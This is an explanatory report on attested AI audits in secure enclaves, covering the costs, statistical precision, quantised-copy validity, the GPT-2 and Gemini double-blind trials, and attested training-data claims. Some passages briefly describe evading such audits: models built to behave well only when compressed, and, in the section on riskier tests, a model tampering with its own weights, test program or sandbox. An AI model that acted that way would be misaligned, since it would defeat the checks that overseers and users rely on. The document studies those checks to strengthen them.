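The prototype costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference according to the paper's table ($5.80 ÷ $0.12), not 21.7 times as the introduction and conclusion state. The 21.7 figure comes from dividing $2.61 by $0.12, which compares an ordinary processor *without* an enclave to a GPU. The paper's "100×" slowdown also matches the processor without an enclave (202 ÷ 2.04 = 99). With the enclave, the GPU is about 110 times as fast.

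The 48-fold increase in cost is the product of three factors. The largest, 21.7, comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. The enclave doubles the hourly price because it gets only four of the machine's eight cores. It also slows the model by about 10%, from 2.04 tokens per second to 1.84, which raises the cost by a factor of 1.11.

The cost is still small for a single audit. Schnabl and colleagues limited each ToxicChat reply to 256 tokens, so 500 replies contain at most 128,000 tokens. Generating that many in the enclave would take about 19 hours and cost $7.42, compared with 11 minutes and 15 cents on the GPU. Reading the prompts may add to the time and cost. An auditor could accept this, but the enclave would be too slow for daily use in a hospital, where a 300-token answer would take 2 minutes and 43 seconds instead of 1.5 seconds.

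Schnabl and colleagues expected a production version on GPUs with TEE features to have an overhead "as small as 5×". They don't state the baseline, but if they meant ordinary GPU inference, the price would be about $0.60 per 100,000 tokens. Later measurements suggest that the overhead could be lower. The losses that Wang and colleagues measured on a confidential H100 at steady request rates correspond to about 1.2 times the normal cost per token, if the hourly price is the same. In a second test, with a fixed number of requests in progress, the gap was between 11.5% and 20.2%. The larger of their two models reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 without it. They advise operators to reserve 15% to 25% more capacity.

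Even the 62.8% loss that Schambach and colleagues measured for short single requests means using 2.7 times the normal computing time. The extra computing time is therefore a fairly weak objection to attested benchmarks run on confidential GPUs, which later trials used.

Engineering time may be a bigger expense. Schnabl and colleagues complain of poor documentation and a lack of easy-to-use libraries. They also had to load weights and datasets while the enclave was running, because large files multiply its memory needs. *Cove*, a 2026 framework, is meant to reduce this work by letting engineers combine reusable steps into different audits instead of designing a new protocol each time. Its open-source version has run an attested benchmark on Intel TDX.

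### How precise an attested score is

A valid attestation can prove that the model scored 51.4% on 500 MMLU questions. Readers usually want to know how well the model would do on similar questions in general. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the score on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and the expected score on the wider range of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The 500 questions are only a sample of that wider range, so the score has a sampling error when used to estimate generalized accuracy.

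For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.514 × 0.486 / 500) = 0.022

The figure of 51.4% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 47.0% to 55.8%. The attestation protects the figure from tampering but doesn't narrow this range.

In the hospital example, the model gave harmful answers to 10 of 500 prompts, or 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%, using Wilson's method, which suits small percentages. If the regulator's limit were 3%, the audit wouldn't establish that the model is below it. With 40 harmful answers out of 2,000, the score would still be 2%, but the interval would narrow to 1.5% to 2.7%. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many questions, so a full-length ToxicChat run in the enclave would cost up to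 $30 instead of $7.42.

The same model can also score differently on a second run. The three processor set-ups in the table used the same 4-bit model, yet their MMLU scores ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute these differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. They had fixed the starting value of the random number generator, but this evidently wasn't enough to make the results reproducible. A second auditor who reruns the test would therefore have to decide in advance how large a difference to tolerate.

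The scoring rule can affect a benchmark result more than chance does. In the enclave, about one in ten MMLU replies wasn't a readable A, B, C or D. Schnabl and colleagues counted these replies as wrong and got 51.4%, and they report that leaving them out gives 57.4%. Because the rule is part of the audit code, whose hash is in the attestation, a provider can't switch to the higher-scoring rule afterwards. But a reader who sees only the percentage wouldn't know which rule the auditor chose.

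This makes the table's comparison with the GPU hard to interpret. The text gives two accuracy figures for the GPU, 54.6% and 58.9%, without explaining how they differ. If the higher one leaves out unreadable replies, the table compares scores calculated by different rules. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula for the standard error of the difference between two scores, which adds the squares of their standard errors and takes the square root. Here that is about 3.1 points. The 7.5-point gap between 51.4% and 58.9% would probably be real, but the 3.2-point gap between 51.4% and 54.6% could easily be chance.

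When two models have answered the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them question by question, which is more precise because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. If two models have the same score but disagree on 50 of the 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1 / 500), or 1.4 points, instead of 3.2.

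Outsiders can't make this comparison from an attested audit, because the TEE publishes only one aggregated result for each model. But the test code could make the comparison inside the TEE and include the difference and its error in the signed result. It could also sign the raw counts. The table's figure of 1.7% toxic replies would be 8.5 out of 500, so either some replies are missing from the count or the figure is wrong. Schnabl and colleagues do skip prompts that are too long, and a signed count such as "8 of 470" would have shown whether that explains the figure.

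### Whether the small copy behaves like the full model

The prepare protocol lets the provider serve the full model to users after the auditor has tested only the small copy. Schnabl and colleagues write that the provider can use the protocol to convince others that the small copy's audit is "a valid approximation". The attestation proves that the small copy came from the full model, so the provider cannot submit an unrelated, better-behaved small model instead. Only testing can show how similarly the small copy and the full model behave.

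Similar average scores are weak evidence of similar behaviour. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared full and quantised models on seven question-answering tasks. Accuracy changed by 2% at most, yet up to 13.6% of the answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the two kinds of switch roughly cancelled out. Quantisation tends to change answers the model was unsure of, which are more often wrong to begin with. When a wrong answer changes on a four-option question, it has at least a one in three chance of becoming right, so the gains make up for most of the losses.

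In a safety audit, the full model and the small copy could each give harmful answers to 10 of 500 prompts, but not the same 10. Their totals could also differ. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In ten of them, text quality stayed about the same or improved while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. One quality measure was a text similarity score much like the one Schnabl and colleagues used for summaries. Language models did the grading, but none of the ten cases changed when a second language model relabelled 11,470 replies.

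Kadadekar's results would be alarming for a provider that tests the full model and ships a compressed one. Attestable Audits can instead test the compressed model while users receive the full one. If the compressed copy refuses less, the audit makes the full model look worse than it is, which is unfair to the provider but not dangerous to patients. The danger arises when the compressed copy behaves better than the original, because the audit then makes the full model look safer than it is.

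Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested Llama-3.2-3B on 400 prompts designed to defeat safety training. The full version complied 45.0% of the time and its 4-bit copy 34.8%. An attested audit of the copy would have understated the full model's compliance by about 10 points, even if every signature was valid. In a different test, Qwen2.5-3B showed the opposite pattern, producing harmful content in 24.2% of replies at 4 bits and 18.0% in the full version.

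Kaya also examined why the effect differs between models. Quantisation adds a small rounding error to each weight. When Kaya shuffled those errors among the weights or replaced them with random errors of the same size, the average effect almost disappeared, so the shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding. The number of bits therefore doesn't predict the change in behaviour, and Kaya concludes that testers have to compare each compressed build with its own original.

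Tests by Kaya and Kadadekar are somewhat reassuring for the prototype. They covered Q4_K_M, the 4-bit format in Schnabl and colleagues' comparison of compression levels and a common choice for running models on ordinary computers. The format didn't change the results for either of the two models Kaya tested it on, and it changed the graded refusal rate by at most 2.7 percentage points in Kadadekar's tests. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds and doesn't recommend approving the format without a safety test. All these models are far smaller than the ones a regulator would worry about most.

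Schnabl and colleagues' evidence is too limited to show whether compression affects safety. They counted toxic replies at three levels of compression and found 10 out of 500 at 2 bits, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits, which they take as a possible sign that compression has little effect. But the 95% interval for the difference between 2 and 4 bits runs from about −1.4 to +2.2 percentage points, so with a toxicity rate of about 2%, the data can't exclude a doubling. They also report that only 1.78% of ToxicChat prompts, or about nine in 500, are attempts to defeat safety training, and those are the prompts on which Kaya's Llama model changed.

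Their tests also don't isolate the effect of compression. In summarisation, the 4-bit and 8-bit models scored almost the same (0.488 and 0.49), but the 16-bit model on the GPU scored 0.58. A jump that large between 8 and 16 bits would be odd when there was almost none between 4 and 8. The GPU also ran different software with a different limit on text length, which may account for much of the gap.

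A dishonest provider could make matters worse by building a model that behaves well only when compressed, in order to pass an attestable audit. Kaya cites earlier work in which researchers deliberately built the opposite, models that behave well uncompressed and badly once compressed. Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar tested whether the audit attack is practical, but the prepare attestation would look the same for such a model as for an honest provider's model.

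The simplest remedy is to serve the small copy, which the inference protocol already allows. The hospital then uses the same file that the auditor tested, though it gets a somewhat weaker model. If the provider insists on serving the full model, the prepare TEE could run both versions on the same questions and sign the number of answers that changed. This would be slow on a processor but only has to happen once for each build.

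With confidential GPUs, the auditor can often test the full model directly. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues expected larger models to need the prepare step because their confidential GPU option couldn't combine several GPUs, which NVIDIA's newer servers can do. They also suggested using the prepare step to attest other changes, such as fine-tuning. An audit done before fine-tuning would be even weaker evidence about the fine-tuned model, because developers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour.

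## What happened when developers and evaluators tried it?

Schnabl and colleagues tested an openly available model on public questions, so their prototype had no real secrets to protect. In a real audit, two organisations would have to agree on what code to run and then trust the machine with something valuable. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, has taken part in two trials of this arrangement. In 2024 it worked with Anthropic and staff of the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute), using public material in place of secrets. In 2026 it worked with Google DeepMind and two outside evaluators on a proprietary model and unpublished test questions.

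### A rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial with Anthropic and AISI, using "secure enclave" to mean a TEE. The report has no printed date, but its image filenames contain the date 19 November 2024, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also places the trial in 2024. Other researchers had already studied the hardware, so the team wanted to find out whether two organisations could use it to agree on a computation and run it together.

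Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a stand-in for its own models. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology problems, stood in for AISI's confidential test data. Each organisation kept its material on its own server, which ran PySyft, OpenMined's software for letting outsiders run approved computations on data they can't see. The TEE was on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined AMD's SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA H100, whose protected mode was still in public beta. To connect the three machines, the organisations had to change their firewall rules and approve each connection from both ends.

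The researcher running the evaluation needed only mock versions of the model and data, with the right format but invented contents, to write and try out the test program. The researcher then submitted the program with rules on its inputs, its outputs and when it could run.

Anthropic and AISI each reviewed the program and the rules. They could also check the TEE through attestation services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA. Trask and colleagues note that anyone could run such a service, but the parties would have to trust whoever ran it. Once both had approved, their servers sent the real model and the five rows to the TEE over encrypted connections. The TEE ran the program, returned the result only to the researcher, and shut down.

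Proposing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and delivering the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The human side of the process took the other 96% of the time, and Trask and colleagues present this as their main finding.

A real audit would probably take far longer than half an hour, because in this trial neither organisation had a secret at risk and the program only had to run GPT-2, a well-known model, on five rows. The report lists three criteria for judging the trial: how far the participants trusted the system, how easy it was to use, and how long each organisation took to obtain internal approval. It gives no measure of trust and no figure for the approval time, which could easily be weeks in a large company.

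The participants did identify some problems. There was too much technical detail, and they wanted something like a web browser's lock icon, which tells users that a connection is secure without showing them the certificates. Reuel and colleagues made much the same request on behalf of ordinary users. The researcher could also see GPT-2's full architecture (how the model is put together). That did no harm with a public model, but a developer would normally want to keep its model's architecture secret as well as the weights.

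### What PySyft adds to the hardware

In an audit, two parties share one TEE, and each needs protection from the other's code as well as from the cloud company. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Gemini trial, explains this with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts a TEE with a short public program that accepts two balances, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything. Both read the program, confirm by attestation that it is the one running, and send in their balances.

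The millionaires can do this because the program contains no secrets. In an audit, the provider's code may reveal how its model works, and the evaluator's code may reveal what the test checks for. Each side might then have to approve code that it can't read in full.

PySyft manages the approvals. It collects code and data from both sides, shows each side the other's code, and runs nothing until both agree. It then sends the result only to the recipients they chose. The hardware can prove that an unaltered copy of PySyft is running, but the hardware itself does not require two approvals.

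The provider blacks out the lines of code it wants to hide, and a companion tool, syft-restrict, checks that those lines call only functions on an agreed list. The list might allow a hidden line to add two tables of numbers, for example, but not to open a network connection. The evaluator then knows that none of the hidden lines can send the test questions elsewhere, without learning which calculations the model performs.

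This works because AI models consist mostly of simple mathematical operations, which are available in open-source libraries and reveal little individually. But the list only restricts where data can go. A provider could use the permitted operations to build a model that refuses every request, and that model would pass the check.

With joint approval, the evaluator also knows how many times the test has run. Trask and colleagues cite a study of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard by Singh and colleagues, who found that one developer had tested 27 private versions of a model and published the best one. With PySyft, a developer could still ask to test 27 versions, but the evaluator would have to approve each run and could publish the total.

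### Testing Gemini with unseen prompts

Google DeepMind announced the second trial on 27 August 2026 in the post *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the test prompts. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the real drug, but these evaluators knew they were testing a Gemini model.

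The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first evaluation. It is a non-profit whose staff include Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The government-backed Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran its own. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had introduced more than a year earlier as the cheapest model in its 2.5 series.

The model ran on one NVIDIA H100 with 80 GB of memory, attached to an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine in Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service for computing on data from several parties. Google loaded the weights uncompressed, so the evaluators didn't need to check whether a compressed copy behaved like the original, as they would with the Cambridge prototype. At two bytes per weight, 80 GB holds at most 40 billion weights, so if the whole model was in the GPU's memory, it was probably far smaller than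 the largest models, which have trillions.

AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for official tests. Even a private prompt is exposed once a tester sends it through a developer's ordinary interface, so AVERI used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed.

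MLCommons had also limited the number of people who saw these prompts. Outside suppliers wrote them under strict non-disclosure terms. The working groups that defined the hazards, which included people from AVERI, generally had no access to the prompts. For the trial, AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's replies.

The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AILuminate also has a category for specialised advice, including health advice, which would matter most to the hospitals in the earlier example, but Trask and colleagues don't list it among the areas tested. They refer to version 1.0 of the benchmark but version 1.4 of its hazard definitions, so it's unclear which version the prompts came from. They describe the Singapore prompts only as a private set for eliciting harmful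 content in Singapore's context.

The table shows what each side does in the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe.

| | Model owner (Google DeepMind) | Evaluator (AVERI or the Singapore institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares, if needed | A mock model, or the name of a standard interface | Mock prompts |
| Checks | The attestation report | The attestation report |
| Submits | The weights and the code that runs the model | The prompts and the evaluation code |
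| Reviews and approves | The evaluator's code, apart from hidden lines | The owner's code, apart from hidden lines |
| Can't see | The prompts and the replies | The weights |

One of the two sides also has to start the TEE and pay for it. The only extra power that side gets is to switch the machine off. It could do this to stop a test that was going badly, but the other side would notice.

### Grading and missing results

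MLCommons normally uses a group of specially tuned AI models to grade replies to AILuminate prompts. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff graded the replies instead. People may judge borderline answers better than software does, but human grading makes the result harder to compare with MLCommons' published grades.

It also means the hardware's proof covers less of the audit. AVERI's staff had to read the replies, so the grading must have happened outside the TEE. An attestation report could support the claim that certain software produced the replies, but not the claim that AVERI counted the harmful ones correctly. Schnabl and colleagues avoided this gap by running the scoring code inside the TEE.

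Google couldn't check the grading either, because it wasn't allowed to see the prompts or the replies. If AVERI reported 10 harmful replies out of 500 and Google suspected that three of them were harmless, AVERI would have to reveal some of its secret prompts to settle the argument. The two sides could instead agree on a neutral third party to review disputed replies, or run an automatic grader inside the TEE and have people check a sample.

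Trask and colleagues publish no scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and they don't report the number of prompts, the running time or how many people graded the replies. Google DeepMind's announcement refers readers to the technical report for the "findings", which concern the procedure, not the model's safety. A published score would also have had limits, since MLCommons warns that doing well on its benchmark doesn't mean a model is safe.

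Leaving out the scores is reasonable in a test of the machinery, but it means nobody has yet shown that this kind of evaluation can produce a public result that a buyer or regulator could use. It also leaves open how a developer would react to a bad score. A company may cooperate more readily when nothing embarrassing about its model will be published.

Neither trial measured how much confidential mode slowed the model down. Both reports cite a loss of under 5%, and the Gemini report takes that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. The loss on an H100 can be several times that, as the earlier measurements showed.

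### Where the Gemini trial fell short of its design

Trask and colleagues are open about several departures from the procedure they recommend.

| What the design requires | What happened in the Gemini trial |
|---|---|
| Evaluators can read the owner's code, or know that its hidden lines call only permitted functions | Gemini needed proprietary functions, so some code could be neither inspected nor restricted |
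| Anyone can rebuild the software above the chip's firmware and get the same measurement | The builds of Confidential Space's operating system use private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce them |
| Each party checks the attestation report itself | Google's services signed and verified the report |
| The evaluator receives only aggregate results | AVERI's staff evaluated individual replies |

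The uninspected code matters most for prompt secrecy, because a hidden function could in principle copy every prompt to another machine without invalidating the attestation report.

Google's model software received the prompts from another program on the same machine, so it didn't need the network to answer them. But the machine must have had a network connection, because the weights and prompts arrived through it. Trask and colleagues don't say whether anything stopped the model software from using that connection.

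They explain that rebuilding Gemini from open-source parts would have been too much engineering work for this project. AVERI knew about the problem and accepted it, and they plan to return to it in future work. That seems a fair choice for a pilot. But the abstract's promise of "cryptographic guarantees" that the developer doesn't receive the prompts is too strong, because AVERI had to trust that Google had not put a leak into its own code.

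Outsiders can't rebuild the operating system, but its open source code, the available reference values, and outside validation of its build process partly make up for this. A relying party can therefore confirm that the machine is running an official release, but has to trust that the release matches the source code. Google's part in verifying the report raises a separate question about how many roles one company should have.

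The trial still improved on the usual arrangement, in which the evaluator sends its prompts to the developer's normal service and the developer promises not to keep them. The developer can break this promise by accident, such as when an engineer forgets about a log file that later ends up in the training data. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they tested. In the Gemini trial, the prompts went to a temporary, encrypted machine outside the normal service, which should prevent most such accidents. It offers less protection against a developer that tries to steal the prompts.

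The trial was a less demanding test for the weights because the TEE was in Google's own cloud, so the weights never left Google's computers. Google still had to trust the arrangement to keep them from AVERI, but the trial doesn't show whether a developer would put its weights on a machine owned by a competitor or a government.

This procedure also gives outsiders less assurance than the one Schnabl and colleagues designed, because it has no step for publishing a hash of the weights or linking the tested model to the one customers use. AVERI may be confident that its prompts stayed secret, but a hospital using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite can't check that it is getting the version AVERI tested. Adding this step should be fairly easy, because the weights are already inside a TEE that could hash them.

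### Whether it was the first

Google DeepMind's claim, in the title of its announcement, to the world's first double-blind AI evaluations is too broad. Schnabl and colleagues had already built a system in 2025 that hid the model from the auditor and the test from the provider. MLCommons had used Confidential Space to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. The 2024 trial had also followed much the same steps with public material.

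The claim in the text of the announcement is narrower, that this was the first double-blind evaluation "of a proprietary, frontier class AI model". Trask and colleagues are more careful still, saying they "believe" it is the first use of the technology to keep both a frontier-class model and another organisation's benchmark secret. This is plausible, since the earlier projects they mention all lacked at least one of those features, but it would be hard to prove because companies and governments don't always announce confidential tests. The paper's 30 authors all belong to organisations that took part, and 15 work for Google.

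Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is proprietary and comes from a leading developer, but it was neither new nor among Google's most capable models at the time, so "frontier class" is a generous description. The trial showed that two organisations with real secrets were willing to put them into the same TEE, and that a small commercial model could run there on one GPU. Protecting the evaluator's secrets depended partly on the developer's good faith.

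### Lawyers, reviewers and money

Like the team behind the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues on the Gemini team concluded that the main bottleneck is now human work rather than the cost of computing. They cite negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, but don't say how many hours or weeks this took. The evidence so far is one timed call about a public model and the participants' impressions of a much larger project.

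*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of earlier work at OpenMined, gives some idea of why it takes so long. Between 2021 and 2023 the designer interviewed and ran workshops with policy advisers and people at AI companies, campaign groups and universities. The account reports that joint projects ran into trouble even when the technical protections worked. People struggled to understand what the low-level security guarantees meant for their organisation, and they weren't sure how the software would enforce the rules they had agreed on.

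The designer sketched screens on which each party could vote on a proposed computation, and a simpler view of the process for staff without technical training. The account is weak evidence by itself because it doesn't give the number of interviews and its author was designing a product for the same organisation. But it fits the request for a lock icon by participants in the 2024 trial. Almost two years later, the Gemini team still described that icon as a future goal.

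OpenMined lists some more mundane obstacles that it says academic research has largely overlooked, such as how to connect two companies without opening new holes in their firewalls, and what to do when they update their software at different times. Companies that need to share a machine may also have conflicting rules about whom they trust. Once both sides have solved these problems for one evaluation, the next should be quicker, at least if the model's code hasn't changed much. Neither report tests this, although the Singapore evaluation would have been a good opportunity to time a repeat, since it followed AVERI's on the same model.

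Evaluators may not have the leverage to insist on better terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between AI companies and outside evaluators, who work without uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest. NPR doesn't discuss the Gemini trial, but this imbalance could matter in cases like AVERI's decision about the uninspected code. An evaluator that refuses such an exception may lose access to the model, while the company loses only a voluntary test. A regulator with legal powers could demand that the code be rewritten or opened to an independent reviewer.

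The organisations in the Gemini trial had links to one another. Andrew Trask, the first author of both reports, is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined names Google among its early funders, though its more recent support came from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It also thanks AVERI's Miles Brundage as one of many people who have guided PySyft over the years. These links don't suggest that anyone behaved improperly, and they probably made a difficult first attempt easier to arrange. But they make it harder to predict how long the process would take between a company and an evaluator that distrust each other, which is when the technology would be most useful.

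### Larger models and riskier tests

Trask and colleagues next want to run evaluations on clusters of many machines, because leading models no longer fit on one GPU. This would create new security problems and more engineering work. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warned earlier that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about a model. Encryption hides the messages' contents, but an observer may still be able to see when they are sent. Evaluators and developers would also have to agree on how to schedule large jobs and who pays for them.

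The Gemini team also suggests using TEEs for tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. They speculate that if a model tried to change its own weights, its test program or its sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. A launch measurement wouldn't show such a change, so evaluators would need additional software that keeps checking for changes during the test and can shut the machine down. They would also have to protect that software from the model.

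## Which other claims about a model can be attested?

Besides a model's benchmark score, a hospital may want to know what data the provider trained it on, how many of those records came from older patients, or whether the model treats men and women alike. Providers often publish such facts in model cards, which are short documents about a model's training, test results and limitations, and in datasheets, which describe datasets. The provider writes both, so readers have to trust that its claims are accurate.

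Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers to calculate some of a model's metrics itself and sign the result. But the provider has to send Hugging Face the model, and this doesn't help with claims about training data that the provider can't disclose. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) moves the calculation into a TEE on the provider's side, producing signed results called "verifiable ML property cards".

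### Turning a script into evidence

Laminator runs a Python script, called a measurer, inside an Intel SGX enclave. The script reads and hashes the model or dataset, calculates the property being attested, and writes a statement such as "model 51 scored 81% on test set 64". The attestation report contains a hash of that statement, and the enclave's measurement covers the script and the software libraries it uses.

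A script that prints "81%" without opening the model would also get a genuine report. The checking software therefore keeps a list of approved enclaves and the kind of statement each may make, so an enclave approved for accuracy scores can't issue claims about training data. The prototype hard-codes this list. Duddu and colleagues suggest that outside endorsers could certify new enclaves, so someone competent still has to read each script.

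The prototype has separate enclaves for dataset statistics, training, test results and individual answers. The test enclave can measure accuracy, resistance to deliberately altered inputs, and fairness. The fairness example is demographic parity, which compares how often two groups receive the same decision:

gap = |P(M(X) = 0 | S = 0) − P(M(X) = 0 | S = 1)|

M(X) is the model's decision about a person X, where 0 could mean a rejection, and S is the person's group. If the model rejects 30% of women and 24% of men, the gap is 6 percentage points.

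Duddu and colleagues tested six small models that predicted income from census records, age group from photographs of faces, or whether a film review was positive. The smallest had 12,290 weights and the largest 14.7 million. Attesting the training or the accuracy score added at most 0.35% to the time that work took in the enclave. The percentage is small partly because the enclave used an ordinary processor, on which training is slow. Training the larger film-review model, which had fewer than 2 million weights, took 59 hours, and attestation added about 0.12 seconds.

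Single answers are a harder case. The smallest model took 0.75 milliseconds to answer, and attesting the answer added almost 30. As a cheaper alternative, the enclave can create a signing key when it starts, attest that key once, and use it to sign every answer. This reduced the extra time to between 17% and 117%, depending on the model. (The paper's table gives 0.17% to 1.17%, because it prints ratios in a row labelled as percentages.)

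### Claims about training data

To attest a property of the training data, the dataset enclave calculates a statistic and binds it to the dataset's hash. Duddu and colleagues did this for the distribution of sex and race in the census and face datasets, overall and within each outcome, such as the share of women among high earners. The attestation added about 0.4% to the processing time for the census data and 2% for the face data.

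An attested statement about a dataset doesn't by itself show that a model was trained on that dataset. A provider could attest that 31% of the records in one dataset come from patients over 65, and then train its model on another. The training attestation rules this out by binding the dataset's hash to the hash of the finished model. But the training has to run inside the TEE, so a provider can't obtain this evidence for a model it has already trained elsewhere.

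The enclave also counts whatever the file contains. If the provider had invented 1,000 elderly patients, or changed the ages of younger ones, the statistic would include them and the signature would still be valid.

### Extending the method to language models

Laminator wasn't designed for the datasets and GPUs that large language models need. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adapts Laminator's approach to an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. It adds the GPU's attestation to the evidence and covers more operations, including data preparation, fine-tuning, quantisation and whole chat sessions.

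A dataset that doesn't fit in the TEE's protected memory has to stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's operator could change a record after the program hashes the file but before training reads that record. The program therefore has to hash each record as training reads it. But training normally reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash, like the boot register described earlier, gives a different result for each order.

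Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with a multiset hash, which multiplies the records' hashes together, so the result is the same whatever order the program reads them in. Suppose three records have the hashes 12, 45 and 31, and the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97. If it reads them in that order, 12 × 45 = 540 leaves 55, and 55 × 31 = 1,705 leaves 56. If it starts with the third record instead, 31 × 12 = 372 leaves 81, and 81 × 45 = 3,645 again leaves 56. The real system divides by a 2,048-bit prime number. It also hashes each record together with its position, so an operator who swaps two records on the disk changes the result. The method works only when the program reads every record exactly once.

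The table shows how much time attestation added in the two studies, compared with the same work in a TEE without attestation. The percentages come from the papers' timings.

| Claim | Duddu and colleagues | Chantasantitam and colleagues, data in memory | Chantasantitam and colleagues, data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of an attribute in a dataset | 0.4% to 2.1% | 0.02% | 74% |
| Training | Up to 0.3% | 0.01% (GPT-2) | 5.9% (GPT-2) |
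| Fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.1% to 0.2% | 1.4% to 2.1% |
| Test score | Up to 0.35% | 0.9% to 2.6% (MMLU) | 8.3% to 12.6% (MMLU) |

Chantasantitam and colleagues attested the fine-tuning and test scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion weights. They also attested the quantisation of the Llama model, which took 5% longer than without attestation.

Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the task. That hardly matters in fine-tuning, where the GPU spends 200 to 380 milliseconds on each record, but it matters a lot when the program only counts words. The provider has to hash and count each dataset only once, because the resulting statistic remains valid for every later use of the same file. A multiset hash based on elliptic curves nearly halved the hashing time, but the tested version can leak information through its timing,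 so it is recommended only for public data.

For individual answers, most of the extra time goes into hashing the model. A single question to the Llama model took 43.3 seconds with attestation and 14.5 without. Attestation added proportionally less time to a session of 50 questions, because the system hashed the model only once. The session took 256 seconds with attestation and 227 without, an increase of 12.8%. The paper's abstract gives an overhead below 11% for common operations, but its table gives 11.4% for this session, calculated as a share of the time with attestation.

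The largest model that Chantasantitam and colleagues trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million weights. They fine-tuned larger models by training only a small set of added weights. They used one GPU throughout and left training across many machines to future research. An attested history of their Llama model would therefore start with the weights Meta published and include no evidence of how Meta trained them.

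### From a dataset to an answer

Attestations become more useful when a relying party can link them. Suppose the hospital's provider trains a model on patient records inside TEEs, the auditor tests the full model on a confidential GPU, and the provider then serves it. With two-digit hashes, the chain of attestations might look like this.

| Signed statement | Hash that must match the next statement | What the hospital can't conclude if this statement is missing |
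|---|---|---|
| In dataset 18, 31% of records come from patients over 65 | 18 | Whether older patients were represented in the original records |
| The cleaning program turned dataset 18 into dataset 73 | 73 | Whether the 31% figure has anything to do with the data used in training |
| Training on dataset 73 produced model 51 | 51 | What data the provider trained the model on |
| Model 51 gave harmful answers to 2% of the prompts in test 64 | 51 | How the model behaves on the auditor's test |
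| Model 51 gave this answer to this prompt | None, but the hospital compares the prompt and answer with its own copies | Whether the tested model produced the answer |

A missing statement doesn't invalidate the rest. Without the training statement, the hospital still knows that the model answering its prompts scored 2% on test 64. Without the final statement, it has documentation for a model that may not be the one it is using. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists lying about the identity of a deployed model among the threats AI governance has to address. It also points out that the company serving a model is often not the one that trained it, so the hospital may need statements from several companies.

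A result can still be misunderstood when the hashes match. The 31% figure describes dataset 18, and the cleaning program might have removed long records, which could be mostly those of older patients. The hospital would need to know what that program does, or ask for the same statistic on the cleaned data. Language models also depend on a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If the provider changed it, the model would receive different input, so Chantasantitam and colleagues hash it separately and require that hash to match too. Their definition of a test score doesn't list the settings for how randomly the model picks its words, so the measured test program would have to fix them.

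If one TEE hashes the dataset in the ordinary way and the next uses a multiset hash, the two values won't match even for identical data. Chantasantitam and colleagues add a "proof of binding", in which a TEE computes both hashes from the same dataset and signs them together. This took 337.5 seconds for one hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. At the same rate, the full collection would take more than nine hours.

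Fine-tuning model 51 into model 52 also breaks the chain, even if the provider attests the change, because the 2% score was measured on model 51.

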